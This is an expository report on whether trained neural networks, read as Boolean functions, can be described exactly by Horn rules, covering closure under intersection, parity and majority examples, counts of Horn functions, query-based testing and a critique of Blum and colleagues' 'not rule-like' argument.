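# Whether trained neural networks can be described by logical rules, and why Horn formulas may not fit them

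## Rules, Horn formulas and a network read as a true-or-false function

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. A trained network may sort loan applications or medical records very accurately, but someone who looks at its weights learns almost nothing about how it will treat the next case. Rule extraction is the attempt to describe a trained network's behaviour with if-then rules that people can read and computers can check. One restricted kind, the Horn rule, has drawn particular interest because checking it takes little computation. Horn rules are named after the logician Alfred Horn, who pointed out their significance in 1951.

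In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) extracted Horn rules from language models but argued that a network is unlikely to match a set of Horn rules exactly, because networks tend not to be "rule-like". Understanding this claim requires some propositional logic and a convention for treating a network as a function with true/false inputs and a true/false output.

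### Variables, models and clauses

A Boolean variable is either true or false. A Boolean function takes a fixed list of such variables and returns true or false for each combination of their values. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a function of three variables has eight possible inputs. The function accepts an input if it returns true and rejects it otherwise.

A formula expresses such a function using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if-then" (→). A model of a formula is an assignment of true and false to the variables that makes the formula true. In machine learning, "model" usually means the network itself, but this report uses the word in the logical sense here. A model can be written as the set of its true variables. If the variables are horse, wings and pegasus, then {horse, wings} means that horse and wings are true and pegasus is false, and ∅ means that all three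 are false.

A clause joins variables and negated variables by "or", as in ¬horse ∨ ¬wings ∨ pegasus. This clause fails in one situation only: horse and wings are both true and pegasus is false. The rule (horse ∧ wings) → pegasus fails in exactly the same situation, so the clause and the rule are one statement in two notations. The conversion always works the same way. Negated variables lose their negation and move into the "if" part, where "and" joins them; the other variables go into the "then" part, where "or" joins them:

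¬p₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬pₙ ∨ q₁ ∨ … ∨ qₘ is the same as (p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) → (q₁ ∨ … ∨ qₘ)

A clause with no negated variables has an empty "if" part, which logicians write as ⊤ ("true"), and its "then" part must always hold. A clause whose variables are all negated has an empty "then" part, written as ⊥ ("impossible").

A formula in conjunctive normal form is a list of rules, called clauses, that must all hold. Every Boolean function has such a formula, which can be built by writing, for each input the function rejects, a clause that fails only on that input. A list of if-then rules can therefore describe any network with true/false inputs and output, so no such network is "not rule-like" in the sense of having no such list. The interesting question is what shape the rules have and how many are needed.

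### Horn rules

A Horn rule comes from a clause with at most one unnegated variable. Its "if" part joins unnegated variables by "and", and its "then" part is a single variable or ⊥ (false). A Horn formula is a set of Horn rules that must all hold. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations* (Persia and Ozaki, 2022) gives the example (horse ∧ wings) → pegasus. A rule ending in ⊥ would be (horse ∧ fish) → ⊥, which means that nothing is both a horse and a fish.

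The rule sunny → (walk ∨ cycle) is not Horn, because its clause form, ¬sunny ∨ walk ∨ cycle, has two unnegated variables. Keeping only one option, as in sunny → walk, gives a Horn rule, but that rule is a stronger claim and is false for someone who cycles on sunny days and never walks.

Persia and Ozaki list two rules that they say Horn logic cannot express, and they are right about only one. Their (¬sunny ∧ happy) → boardgame night is equivalent to happy → (sunny ∨ boardgame night), which is not Horn because it has two variables in the "then" part. But their (empty fridge ∧ hungry) → ¬happy is equivalent to (empty fridge ∧ hungry ∧ happy) → ⊥, which is Horn. A rule is Horn if its clause form has at most one unnegated variable, so a "not" in the "then" part doesn't stop a rule from being Horn.

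People accept this restriction mostly because reasoning with Horn formulas takes polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. Persia and Ozaki, as well as Blum and colleagues, give this as an advantage of extracting Horn rules. The reasoning can be done by hand by starting with the variables already known to be true, finding a rule whose whole "if" part is among them, adding its "then" part, and repeating until nothing new turns up. Garg covers this procedure, usually called forward chaining, in *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms*, a University of Texas text.

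Suppose the rules are (horse ∧ wings) → pegasus, pegasus → flies and (flies ∧ caged) → ⊥. Horse and wings give pegasus, pegasus gives flies, and then the chain stops. If caged is also a starting fact, the chain reaches ⊥, so nothing can be a caged winged horse without breaking a rule. Each useful step makes at least one more variable true, so with n variables the chain ends after at most n additions. We can use the same procedure to test whether the rules imply another rule, such as (horse ∧ wings) → flies. We assume horse and wings, run the chain, and check whether flies or ⊥ appears.

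The procedure fails on a rule such as sunny → (walk ∨ cycle). Once sunny is true, walk or cycle must be true, but the rule doesn't determine which, so one has to try walk, then go back and try cycle if walk leads to a contradiction. Thirty rules of this kind can produce 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Clever programs usually avoid most of them, but deciding whether an arbitrary formula in conjunctive normal form has a model is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case.

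Horn rules are also easy to read when they are short, since each one has a single conclusion and makes sense without the others. But the rules that Persia and Ozaki extracted from a network trained on liver-cancer data have around 40 variables in the "if" part, which is too many to take in at a glance.

### From a trained network to a Boolean function

Some networks are Boolean functions already. The building block is the threshold unit, a neuron that outputs true when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, work through a unit with three inputs that outputs true exactly when

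1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

where a true input counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The table gives the sum for all eight inputs, and adds what the same unit would do with a threshold of 1.00.

| True inputs | Weighted sum | Threshold 0.52 | Threshold 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | rejects | rejects |
| {A} | 1.15 | accepts | accepts |
| {B} | 0.95 | accepts | rejects |
| {C} | −1.05 | rejects | rejects |
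| {A, B} | 2.10 | accepts | accepts |
| {A, C} | 0.10 | rejects | rejects |
| {B, C} | −0.10 | rejects | rejects |
| {A, B, C} | 1.05 | accepts | accepts |

With the original threshold, Shi and colleagues write the function as [¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B], which requires at least one of A and B if C is false, and both if C is true. As a list of rules, this becomes C → A, C → B and ⊤ → (A ∨ B). The last rule is not Horn, and no equivalent formula is Horn either, because the unit accepts {A} and {B} but rejects ∅, the set of variables they share. Raising the threshold to 1.00 without changing the weights gives the rules ⊤ → A and C → B, which are both Horn.

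If every neuron in a network is a threshold unit and the inputs are true/false, then every signal inside the network is also true/false, and the network is a Boolean function that one can work out from the weights. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, reports that this approach has handled networks with hundreds of inputs. Most networks, however, take numbers or text and output a score, so someone has to choose how to convert these into true and false.

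Numerical inputs have to be cut into ranges, with one variable per range. Persia and Ozaki had 26 numerical measurements on each liver-cancer patient and cut each into low, middle and high. Cigarette packs per year, for instance, became 0 to 50, over 50 to 200, and over 200 to 510. In a decision tree, the tests already give the cuts. Darwiche has a tree that tests age only at 18 and 40 and body mass index (BMI) only at 25, 27 and 30, so two people in the same ranges always get the same answer and cutting loses nothing. A network has no such cuts, so Persia and Ozaki cut the data first and trained the network afterwards. If the network was trained on the raw numbers, one number has to be picked to stand for each range, and the network may well treat 60 packs and 190 packs differently even though they fall in the same range.

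Categories are more straightforward, because each value gets its own variable. Blum and colleagues tested language models that predict a missing word, using sentences about a person with "He" or "She" left blank. They described each person with 26 variables: five for period of birth, nine for continent, ten for occupation and two for gender. With this encoding, one still has to decide how the Boolean function treats impossible combinations. Of the 2²⁶ possible inputs, about 67 million, only 1,980 have no more than one true variable in each group (6 × 10 × 11 × 3, counting "none" as an option). The rest combine values that exclude each other, such as two continents of birth. If the Boolean function rejects all of those, it obeys rules like (Africa ∧ Europe) → ⊥, which result from the encoding and tell us nothing about the language model.

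The last step is to turn the output score into a yes or a no. Darwiche describes a classifier (not a neural network, but the step is the same) that estimates from three medical tests how likely a patient is to be pregnant, and answers yes if the probability is at least 0.90. Instead of using a fixed cut-off, Blum and colleagues compared the pronoun the language model rated likelier with the person's recorded gender, and counted the input as accepted if the two matched. For a male nurse born in Germany in 1905, the model gave "She" a probability of 0.79 and "He" 0.07, so the input was rejected, as it would have been if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49.

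The Boolean function therefore depends on both the network and all of these decisions. Changing the threshold can turn a function that is not Horn into one that is, as the table shows. Moving a cut can create or destroy a rule. For example, Blum and colleagues extracted (singer ∧ male) → before 1875 from one language model, a rule that can't be written without a cut at 1875. Renaming a variable can also make a rule Horn. Replacing "cycle" with "no cycling", which is true when cycle is false, turns sunny → (walk ∨ cycle) into (sunny ∧ no cycling) → walk.

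Persia and Ozaki used that last trick systematically. They gave each of their 102 variables a twin to stand for its negation, for 204 in total, and added a rule (v ∧ v̂) → ⊥ for each pair so that a variable v and its twin v̂ are never both true. They rightly call this a weak form of negation, since both can still be false. Ruling that out would require v ∨ v̂, which is not Horn. They also correctly note that every trained network of this sort has a formula that agrees with it on every input. But with 204 true/false variables, a complete table of the function would have about 10⁶¹ rows, so knowing that the formula exists does not help anyone find it.

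### Constraints and decision rules

People use rules extracted from networks in two ways, as constraints and as decision rules. A constraint is a rule that holds for every input the network accepts. In a decision rule the implication runs the other way, so if an input meets the rule's conditions, the network gives it the class label in the rule's "then" part.

Darwiche's tree for age and BMI shows both. Read as decision rules, the "yes" answers come out as:

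- (under 18 ∧ BMI 30 or more) → yes
- (18 to under 40 ∧ BMI 27 or more) → yes
- (40 or over ∧ BMI 25 or more) → yes

Each corresponds to one or more paths through the tree, and joining their "if" parts by "or" gives a formula for the whole class. As constraints on the people who get a "yes", the same tree comes out as:

- BMI under 25 → ⊥
- (under 18 ∧ BMI 25 to under 27) → ⊥
- (under 18 ∧ BMI 27 to under 30) → ⊥
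- (18 to under 40 ∧ BMI 25 to under 27) → ⊥

Provided that everybody falls into exactly one age range and one BMI range, the two lists pick out the same people.

Almost any decision rule looks like a Horn rule, since it joins conditions with "and" and then gives a single label. Such rules can express any Boolean function if each condition and its opposite have separate variables, with at most one rule needed for each accepted input. So a list of rules of the form "if this and this, then yes" is no evidence that the network is close to a Horn formula. The claim by Blum and colleagues is about whether Horn rules, used as constraints, can define exactly the set of inputs that the network accepts.

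In practice, a rule often both constrains the inputs and predicts a label, because researchers include the label among the inputs. Persia and Ozaki made "survives" one of the variables in a patient's record and trained their network to accept a record if it broke none of the rules they had drawn from the patient data. A rule ending in "survives" therefore constrains whole records, though a doctor would read it as a prediction. Blum and colleagues similarly included gender among the inputs. Their rule (nurse ∧ male) → ⊥ constrains the inputs for which the pronoun matches the recorded gender. In effect, it means that the language model writes "She" for nurses.

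For a given choice of variables and threshold, is the Boolean function of a trained network ever exactly a Horn formula, and if not, how far off is it? Where Horn rules do not fit, how well can rules of any kind summarise what the network does?

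## Which functions a Horn formula can express

A Horn formula can exactly express a Boolean function if and only if the set of inputs the function accepts is closed under intersection. This means that for any two accepted inputs, the input in which only their shared true variables are true is also accepted. For example, if a function accepts {a, b} and {b, c}, where each set lists the true variables, a Horn formula can express it only if it also accepts {b}. We can therefore tell whether a function is Horn from its accepted inputs alone, without looking for any rules. In terms of sets, Blum and colleagues claim that the inputs a trained network accepts are very unlikely to be closed under intersection.

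### Closure under intersection

To see why the models of a Horn formula are closed under intersection, take two models, x and y, and any rule in the formula. If x ∩ y lacks some variable in the rule's "if" part, the rule holds there automatically. Otherwise x and y both contain the whole "if" part. The "then" part must be a variable, because x would break the rule if it were ⊥. Since x and y both obey the rule, both contain that variable, and so does x ∩ y. Every rule therefore holds on x ∩ y, so x ∩ y is a model.

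This argument fails for a rule with two options in its "then" part. The inputs {sunny, walk} and {sunny, cycle} both satisfy sunny → (walk ∨ cycle), but their intersection {sunny} does not, because it contains neither walk nor cycle.

Conversely, any set of inputs that is closed under intersection is the set of models of some Horn formula. We build the formula from one rule for each rejected input z. The "if" part of the rule contains all the variables true in z. The "then" part depends on the accepted inputs that contain all of z's variables. If there are none, the "then" part is ⊥. Otherwise, their intersection is also accepted, because the set is closed. The intersection contains all of z's variables but can't be z itself, which the function rejects, so it has at least one variable that z lacks. We use one such variable as the "then" part. Each rule fails on its own z and holds on every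 accepted input, so the formula's models are exactly the accepted inputs.

Kautz, Kearns and Selman (1994), in *Horn Approximations of Empirical Data*, give an example with four variables and the three models {a, b, c}, {b, d} and {a}. The set isn't closed, since {a, b, c} and {b, d} share {b}, and {a} and {b, d} share nothing. Adding {b} and ∅ closes it, and the five models are then exactly those of this Horn formula:

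- (a ∧ b) → c
- (b ∧ c) → a
- (a ∧ d) → ⊥
- d → b
- c → b

Writing one rule per rejected input would have taken eleven rules, so this construction proves that a formula exists but doesn't produce a short one.

Kautz and colleagues credit the theorem to J. C. C. McKinsey, who proved a version for a richer logic in 1943, and they write that his proof led to the original definition of Horn clauses. Horn's *On sentences which are true of direct unions of algebras* (1951) is about which statements stay true when one combines several algebraic structures into a larger one. In the combined structure, a basic fact holds only if it holds in every component. With plain true/false variables, combining two models this way gives their intersection. Dechter and Pearl (1992), in *Structure identification in relational data*, gave a direct proof for propositional logic. They also showed that, from the complete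 list of accepted inputs, one can find a Horn formula for it, or find that there is none, in time polynomial in the length of the list.

Nobody has such a list for a large network, but by the theorem, three membership queries can still be enough to show that a network is not Horn. A membership query runs the network on one chosen input to see whether the network accepts it. If the network accepts two inputs but rejects their intersection, no Horn formula matches it.

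With the 26 variables that Blum and colleagues used, the intersection of a nurse born in Europe and an otherwise identical nurse born in Africa is a nurse with no continent of birth. Whether the function is Horn therefore depends partly on how the language model responds to incomplete descriptions.

### Majority and parity

The majority function of three inputs, "at least two of a, b and c are true", is a threshold unit with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. It accepts {a, b} and {b, c} but rejects their intersection, {b}, so it isn't Horn. Its rules are ⊤ → (a ∨ b), ⊤ → (a ∨ c) and ⊤ → (b ∨ c), each with two options in the "then" part.

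Now replace each variable by its negation, so that a′ is true when a is false, and likewise for b′ and c′. At least two of the original variables are true exactly when at most one of the new ones is. The same function becomes three Horn rules:

- (a′ ∧ b′) → ⊥
- (a′ ∧ c′) → ⊥
- (b′ ∧ c′) → ⊥

Only the names of the function's inputs have changed. Majority fails the closure test because of the choice of which state of each input to call "true", so the failure doesn't show that the function has no simple rules.

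Flipping variables cannot make three-input parity Horn. The function accepts an input if an odd number of its variables are true, so it accepts {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, b, c}. It is not Horn because it rejects ∅, the intersection of {a} and {b}. Flipping one variable changes an odd count into an even one, so the function then accepts ∅, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. This version is not Horn either, because it rejects {a}, the intersection of {a, b} and {a, c}. Each further flip switches between these two versions, so all eight choices of flips give one of them. The same argument works for parity of any larger number of inputs.

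Even so, parity comes fairly close in its rule list. The odd version has four rules:

- ⊤ → (a ∨ b ∨ c)
- (a ∧ b) → c
- (a ∧ c) → b
- (b ∧ c) → a

The rule with three options is the only one that isn't Horn. If we drop it, the remaining formula accepts one extra input, ∅, and classifies the other seven correctly. So a function that isn't Horn under any flip can still agree with a Horn formula on seven of eight inputs.

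### Functions that only rise or only fall

Majority is a monotone function, meaning that making more variables true never turns an accepted input into a rejected one. Hardly any monotone functions are Horn. Suppose a monotone function accepts at least one input and is Horn, so its accepted inputs are closed under intersection. Then the intersection of all its accepted inputs, m, is also accepted. Every accepted input contains m, and every input that contains m is accepted because the function is monotone. The function therefore checks only whether all the variables in m are true, which is a single "and". If m is empty, the function accepts everything. The only other monotone Horn function accepts nothing.

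By contrast, every decreasing function is Horn. A function is decreasing if making variables false in an accepted input never leads to a rejection. Making some variables false in either of two accepted inputs gives their intersection, so the function must accept that as well. All the rules can end in ⊥, with one rule for each minimal set of variables whose joint truth makes the function reject.

Every single threshold unit becomes a falling function after suitable flips. We flip each input that has a positive weight and leave the others alone. Making any of the resulting variables true can then only lower the weighted sum or leave it unchanged. The unit from Shi and colleagues, which accepts when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52, has two positive weights. Writing A′ and B′ for the negations of A and B turns its condition into

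1.15·A′ + 0.95·B′ + 1.05·C ≤ 1.58

Each of the three terms is under 1.58, but any two add up to at least 2.00. So the unit accepts exactly when at most one of A′, B′ and C is true, which is again the majority function with its inputs renamed.

A network with several layers may not be Horn under any flip of its inputs, even when each of its units can be made Horn. For example, three threshold units with outputs t₁, t₂ and t₃ can output true when at least one, at least two and at least three of a, b and c are true, respectively. A fourth unit that outputs true when t₁ − t₂ + t₃ ≥ 1 then computes three-input parity. Each of the four units is Horn after suitable flips of its own inputs, but parity isn't Horn under any flip of a, b and c. This example doesn't show whether training tends to produce such functions.

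Flips can also turn a Horn function into a non-Horn one when the variables encode categories. Suppose a function rejects any input with two continents of birth and accepts two people who differ only in that one was born in Africa and the other in Europe. The rule (Africa ∧ Europe) → ⊥ is Horn. If we flip both variables, it becomes ⊤ → (not Africa ∨ not Europe), which isn't. No other Horn formula can express the flipped function either, because the intersection of the two accepted people is now someone born on both continents, whom the function rejects. For such a function, at most one of the continents can be flipped, so the encoding may rule out the flips that a threshold unit needs.

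### The price in rules

A function can be Horn and still need many rules. The majority function of 21 inputs, for example, accepts when at least 11 are true. After all 21 inputs are flipped, it rejects whenever at least 11 of the new variables are true, so it needs a separate rule ending in ⊥ for each of the 352,716 ways to choose 11 of the 21 variables.

The function that accepts an input when at most 10 of its 21 variables are true needs a list of 352,716 rules, and allowing rules that aren't Horn doesn't shorten it. The function rejects any input z with exactly 11 true variables, so some rule must fail on z. That rule's "if" variables are all true in z, and its "then" variables are all false. If the rule had ten or fewer "if" variables, it would also fail on the input in which only those variables are true, which the function accepts. The "if" part must therefore contain all 11 true variables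 of z, so each of the 352,716 inputs with 11 true variables needs its own rule. A threshold unit can express the same function with 21 equal weights and one threshold.

Kautz and colleagues prove a similar result for a function with n pairs of variables that accepts an input if both variables are false in at least one pair. With 20 pairs, its shortest list has 2²⁰ rules, slightly over a million, each with 20 variables in its "if" part. Instead of rules, they suggest storing what they call characteristic models, the accepted inputs that are not intersections of other accepted inputs. Intersecting these models produces all the other accepted inputs. The function with 20 pairs has at most 1,140 of them. Characteristic models also allow fast reasoning. A Horn rule that holds for all of them holds for every accepted input, because any intersection of inputs that obey a Horn rule also obeys it.

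This alternative does not always help. Kautz and colleagues also describe a formula made up of (a ∧ b) → ⊥, (c ∧ d) → ⊥ and so on, which for 40 variables has 20 short rules but more than a million characteristic models. The flipped majority function of 21 inputs is large in both forms. Its characteristic models are the inputs with exactly ten true variables, and there are 352,716 of them, the same as the number of rules.

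Extra variables can shorten the list. Let s(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i flipped inputs are true. Rules such as (xᵢ ∧ s(i − 1, j)) → s(i, j + 1) keep a running count, and a final rule s(21, 11) → ⊥ rejects the input if the count reaches 11. Fewer than 500 Horn rules then replace the 352,716, but a reader has to follow about 200 extra variables to understand them.

Extra variables can shorten a Horn formula, but they can't make a non-Horn function Horn. If x satisfies the rules with one setting of the extra variables and y with another, then the intersection of the two complete assignments also satisfies the rules, so x ∩ y is accepted. The accepted inputs are therefore still closed under intersection.

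### A second variable for every negation

Extra variables do make a difference if each one comes with the input and records a negation, like the twins that Persia and Ozaki added. Their method works for any Boolean function. Call an input consistent if exactly one of v and its twin v̂ is true for each pair. Every clause then becomes a Horn rule, because we can move each variable from the "then" part to the "if" part in the form of its twin. Three-input parity turns into these four rules:

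- (â ∧ b̂ ∧ ĉ) → ⊥
- (a ∧ b ∧ ĉ) → ⊥
- (a ∧ b̂ ∧ c) → ⊥
- (â ∧ b ∧ c) → ⊥

On consistent inputs, they accept exactly what parity accepts. The theorem about intersections still holds. The accepted inputs {a} and {b} are now {a, b̂, ĉ} and {â, b, ĉ}, and their intersection is {ĉ}, in which neither a nor â is true. The Horn formula must therefore accept {ĉ}, but {ĉ} isn't the translation of any original input. Two different consistent inputs never have a consistent intersection, so closure no longer restricts the original function.

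Persia and Ozaki used such incomplete inputs because their medical records had missing values. If neither v nor v̂ is true, the value is unknown. They also wanted to describe a network's answers on incomplete inputs, and those answers may or may not fit a Horn formula.

Doubling also weakens the fast reasoning that makes Horn formulas attractive. Suppose the rules are a → b and â → b. Every consistent input makes either a or â true, so b is always true. But forward chaining with no starting facts derives nothing, because neither a nor â is known to be true. Deriving b requires the clause a ∨ â, which isn't Horn. Forward chaining still never derives anything false, but it misses conclusions that depend on a variable being either true or false.

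Any Boolean function can be written as a Horn formula if the variables are doubled, meaning that each one is paired with a second variable for its negation. The formula matches the function on consistent inputs, where the two variables in each pair have opposite values. The claim by Blum and colleagues is therefore nontrivial only if the variables are fixed beforehand and don't come with their negations.

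### How many functions are Horn

For two variables, 14 of the 16 Boolean functions are Horn. The exceptions are "a or b" and "a or b but not both", which both accept {a} and {b} but reject their intersection, ∅. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the counts for up to seven variables under the title *Number of ACI algebras (or semilattices) on n generators*.

| Variables | Boolean functions | Horn functions | Share that is Horn |
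|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 122 | 47.7% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 4,960 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 2,771,104 | 0.065% |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 151,947,502,948 | about 1 in 121 million |

The entry describes Horn clauses as having at most one negated variable, whereas the usual definition allows at most one unnegated variable. The counts are the same under both definitions, because swapping true and false in every input matches each function in one class with exactly one in the other.

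A separate count, of Moore families, confirms the figures in the table. A Moore family is a collection of sets that is closed under intersection and includes the set of all the variables. Adding or removing that full set never affects closure, since intersecting it with any other set gives that other set, so there are exactly twice as many Horn functions as Moore families. OEIS's *Number of ACI algebras (or semilattices) on n generators with no annihilator* lists 61 Moore families for three variables, 2,480 for four, 1,385,552 for five and 75,973,751,474 for six, and doubling these gives the numbers in the table.

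The share of Boolean functions that are Horn falls just as clearly from three variables to four if functions that differ only in the order of their variables count as one. OEIS's *Number of nonisomorphic systems enumerated by A102897* lists 38 Horn functions for three variables, out of 80 Boolean functions counted the same way, and 368 for four, out of 3,984.

Even with flips, few functions can be made Horn. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which ones to flip, so the number of functions that some flip makes Horn is at most 2ⁿ times the number of Horn functions. That is at most 2.1% of all functions for five variables and one in 1.9 million for six.

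Horn functions are a small share of all functions, but there are still roughly 2^C(n, n/2) of them for large n, where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n variables. Persia and Ozaki give this estimate and a standard formula for how many random examples are enough to ensure, with high probability, that a Horn formula matching the network on all of them also matches it on nearly all inputs. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. For their 204 variables, it is more than 10⁶⁰, too many examples to collect in practice.

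A Boolean function picked at random is almost certainly not Horn, even with as few as ten variables. But training doesn't pick functions at random, so we can infer little about trained networks from this until we know which functions training tends to produce.

### Testing a particular network

For many functions that aren't Horn, a few random queries are enough to show it. For parity of many inputs, the intersection of two random accepted inputs is rejected about half the time. Majority of 21 inputs accepts only inputs with at least 11 true variables, and two random accepted inputs share about seven on average, so nearly every pair has a rejected intersection.

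For some functions, the evidence that they aren't Horn is much harder to find. Consider a function of 20 variables that accepts every input except the one where p and q are false and the other 18 variables are true. It isn't Horn, because the rejected input is the intersection of two accepted inputs, the one where only p is false and the one where only q is false. But among the roughly 550 billion pairs of accepted inputs, this is the only pair whose intersection is rejected. The function differs from a Horn function on only one input in about a million, so for most purposes it hardly matters that it isn't Horn.

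Confirming with certainty that a function is Horn can require querying almost every input. Suppose a network has accepted every input we tried, but we haven't tried some input with at least two false variables. That input is the intersection of two larger ones, so if the network rejected only that input, the function wouldn't be Horn. We therefore have to query every input with two or more false variables, which takes 2ⁿ − n − 1 queries. For the 26 variables of Blum and colleagues, that is 67,108,837 of 67,108,864 inputs. Someone may find a shorter proof by inspecting the weights, but not through queries alone.

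A more modest goal is to distinguish Horn functions from functions that are far from Horn, meaning that they differ from every Horn function on at least a fraction ε of all inputs. *Testing Intersecting and Union-Closed Families* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem for union-closed functions, where the union of any two accepted inputs must also be accepted. Swapping true and false in every input turns unions into intersections without changing distances or the number of queries, so the paper's results apply directly to Horn functions.

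Their algorithm, in its Horn version, draws a random input x and queries the inputs in which all of x's true variables are also true. If the network rejects x but x is the intersection of some of the accepted inputs, the network isn't Horn. Accepting every such x would make the function Horn (the resulting formula is called its Horn envelope). A function at distance at least ε from every Horn function must therefore have at least ε·2ⁿ of these inputs, and a random draw hits one with probability at least ε. To save queries, the algorithm ignores inputs with unusually many or unusually few true variables.

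For 26 variables and a distance of 1%, about 230 draws give a 90% chance of a hit. Each draw takes about 38,000 queries on average, for a total of almost nine million. That is fewer than 67 million, but still a lot of queries for a language model. For n variables and a distance of ε, the number of queries grows roughly like n to the power √(n·log(1/ε)), which is faster than any fixed power of n.

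Chen and colleagues also prove that no method that chooses all its queries in advance can test every function with few queries. Their proof starts with a function of a few variables that accepts only two opposite inputs, such as {a, b} and {c, d}. The only evidence that no Horn formula expresses this function is that it accepts both inputs but rejects their intersection, ∅. They hide many variants of this function inside a larger one, whose remaining variables determine which variant is active. To find the evidence, a tester has to query two inputs that activate the same variant but differ in all of the few variables that matter, without knowing which variables those are. Changing many variables at once will probably activate a different variant, but changing only a few will probably miss some that matter.

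From this they derive a minimum of n^(c·log(1/ε)) queries, where c is a positive constant. The proof doesn't cover methods that choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, but it rules out any other method whose number of queries is polynomial in both n and 1/ε. At a fixed distance such as 1%, the minimum is a fixed power of n, so a practical test may still exist. Chen and colleagues leave open the wide gap between this minimum and the number of queries the known algorithm needs.

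Testing whether a function is monotone is much easier, even though the definition looks similar. *Quantum Copy Complexity of Testing Monotonicity and Other Properties* (Naik, 2026) lists a method that needs about √n/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a recent lower bound that nearly matches it in n. Naik's own results are for a quantum tester that receives copies of a state encoding the function's whole truth table. At a small fixed distance, about n copies are enough to test monotonicity, but testing closure under union takes at least on the order of n² copies. By the mirror-image argument, the same lower bound applies to testing Horn functions.

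## The argument that networks are not rule-like, premise by premise

Queries alone can rarely confirm that a large network is Horn, so a general argument about trained networks would be useful. Blum and colleagues offer one in passing. They write that "neural networks tend not to be *rule-like*", whereas a Horn formula is exactly a set of rules, and conclude that a network is unlikely to match a Horn formula exactly. They don't define "rule-like" or support the claim about networks with a citation or measurement. They were explaining why they built an algorithm that handles non-Horn functions, and for that it would be enough if some networks were not Horn. A claim about trained networks in general needs more support.

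Their argument from rule-likeness has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trained networks tend not to be rule-like.
2. A Horn formula is exactly a set of rules.
3. Therefore, a trained network's Boolean function is unlikely to be exactly a Horn formula.

The introduction to their paper suggests a different argument, which doesn't depend on what "rule-like" means:

1. Networks can in principle represent any Boolean function.
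2. A Horn formula can express a function only if the accepted inputs are closed under intersection.
3. Therefore, a trained network's Boolean function is very unlikely to be exactly a Horn formula.

Both arguments leave out a premise. The argument from rule-likeness works only if every function that a Horn formula can express is rule-like in the same sense that networks supposedly are not. The argument in the introduction works only if few functions are closed under intersection and training doesn't favour those few.

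### Four meanings of "rule-like"

Calling a network rule-like could mean that some set of rules expresses its function, that a few short rules are enough to express it, that it always obeys certain rules, or that it computes its answers by applying rules.

If "rule-like" means expressible by rules, the claim about networks is false, because every Boolean function can be written exactly as a list of rules. This follows from Blum and colleagues' own definitions, because they call every clause a rule and note that every formula is equivalent to a set of clauses. They may have meant only Horn rules, but then "networks tend not to be rule-like" just means that networks tend not to be Horn, and the argument assumes its conclusion.

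If "rule-like" means expressible by a few short rules, the claim may well be true of many networks, but it tells us little about whether they are Horn. All four combinations occur:

| Condition for accepting an input | Horn? | Rules in the shortest list |
|---|---|---|
| (horse ∧ wings) → pegasus | yes | 1 |
| sunny → (walk ∨ cycle) | no | 1 |
| At most 10 of 21 variables are true | yes | 352,716 |
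| An odd number of 21 variables are true | no | 1,048,576 |

The third row is the majority function with its inputs flipped. The last row is parity, which needs a separate rule for every rejected input because changing any one variable turns a rejected input into an accepted one.

Length also depends on which terms the rules can use. "At most 10 of the 21 are true" and "an odd number are true" are short sentences, and they become long lists only because clauses have no way to express counts. Blum and colleagues seem to expect short descriptions. In the next paragraph of their paper, they argue that their algorithm is practical because real-world data tend to have many variables but small formulas. If this also holds for networks trained on such data, those networks are rule-like in the sense of having short descriptions.

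A network can make an exception to a Horn rule and still compute a Horn function. Suppose a network accepts every input except those that break the rule (nurse ∧ male) → ⊥, but makes one exception, for a male nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934. With the 26 variables that Blum and colleagues used, 24 longer Horn rules describe its function exactly. Two of them are (nurse ∧ male) → Europe and (nurse ∧ male) → between 1892 and 1934. The other 22 have the form (nurse ∧ male ∧ v) → ⊥, one for each remaining variable v.

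Adding a second exception, for an otherwise identical nurse born in Africa, means the function is no longer Horn, because the two exceptions intersect in a male nurse with no continent of birth, whom the network rejects. A general rule can therefore have an exception in a Horn function, but whether further exceptions stop the function from being Horn depends on what the exceptions have in common.

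A network can also satisfy many Horn rules on every input without being Horn. Three-input parity, for example, satisfies the three Horn rules in its list but rejects ∅, which those rules allow. So even if a network satisfied a long list of Horn rules, we would still have to check that it accepts every input those rules allow.

The last meaning concerns what happens inside the network. For example, the function that accepts an input if at most one of a, b and c is true can be computed by a network with three hidden units, each of which detects one pair of true variables, and an output unit that outputs true if none of them is active. Each hidden unit corresponds to a rule, such as (a ∧ b) → ⊥. The same function can be computed by a single threshold unit with three weights of −1 and a threshold of −1, and no part of that unit corresponds to a particular rule. The function is Horn whichever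 network computes it, so finding that networks don't compute by rules would not show that their functions aren't Horn.

### The dispute over the English past tense

The idea that networks behave lawfully without containing rules is much older than the attempts to extract Horn rules from language models. A long dispute over it began after *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that learned to form the past tense. Regular verbs follow a strict rule, in which the last sound of the stem determines the pronunciation of "-ed" (compare "patted", "sagged" and "sacked"), but irregular verbs such as "go" and "sing" do not.

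Children seem to discover the rule for forming the past tense. At first they use a few common past forms correctly, most of them irregular, such as "came" and "went". Later they start to say "comed" or "camed", and they readily produce "ricked" as the past tense of the invented verb "rick". Eventually they use the correct irregular forms again, while still adding the regular ending to new verbs. Many linguists took the middle stage as evidence that the child has acquired a rule, stored in the mind in a form the child can't put into words.

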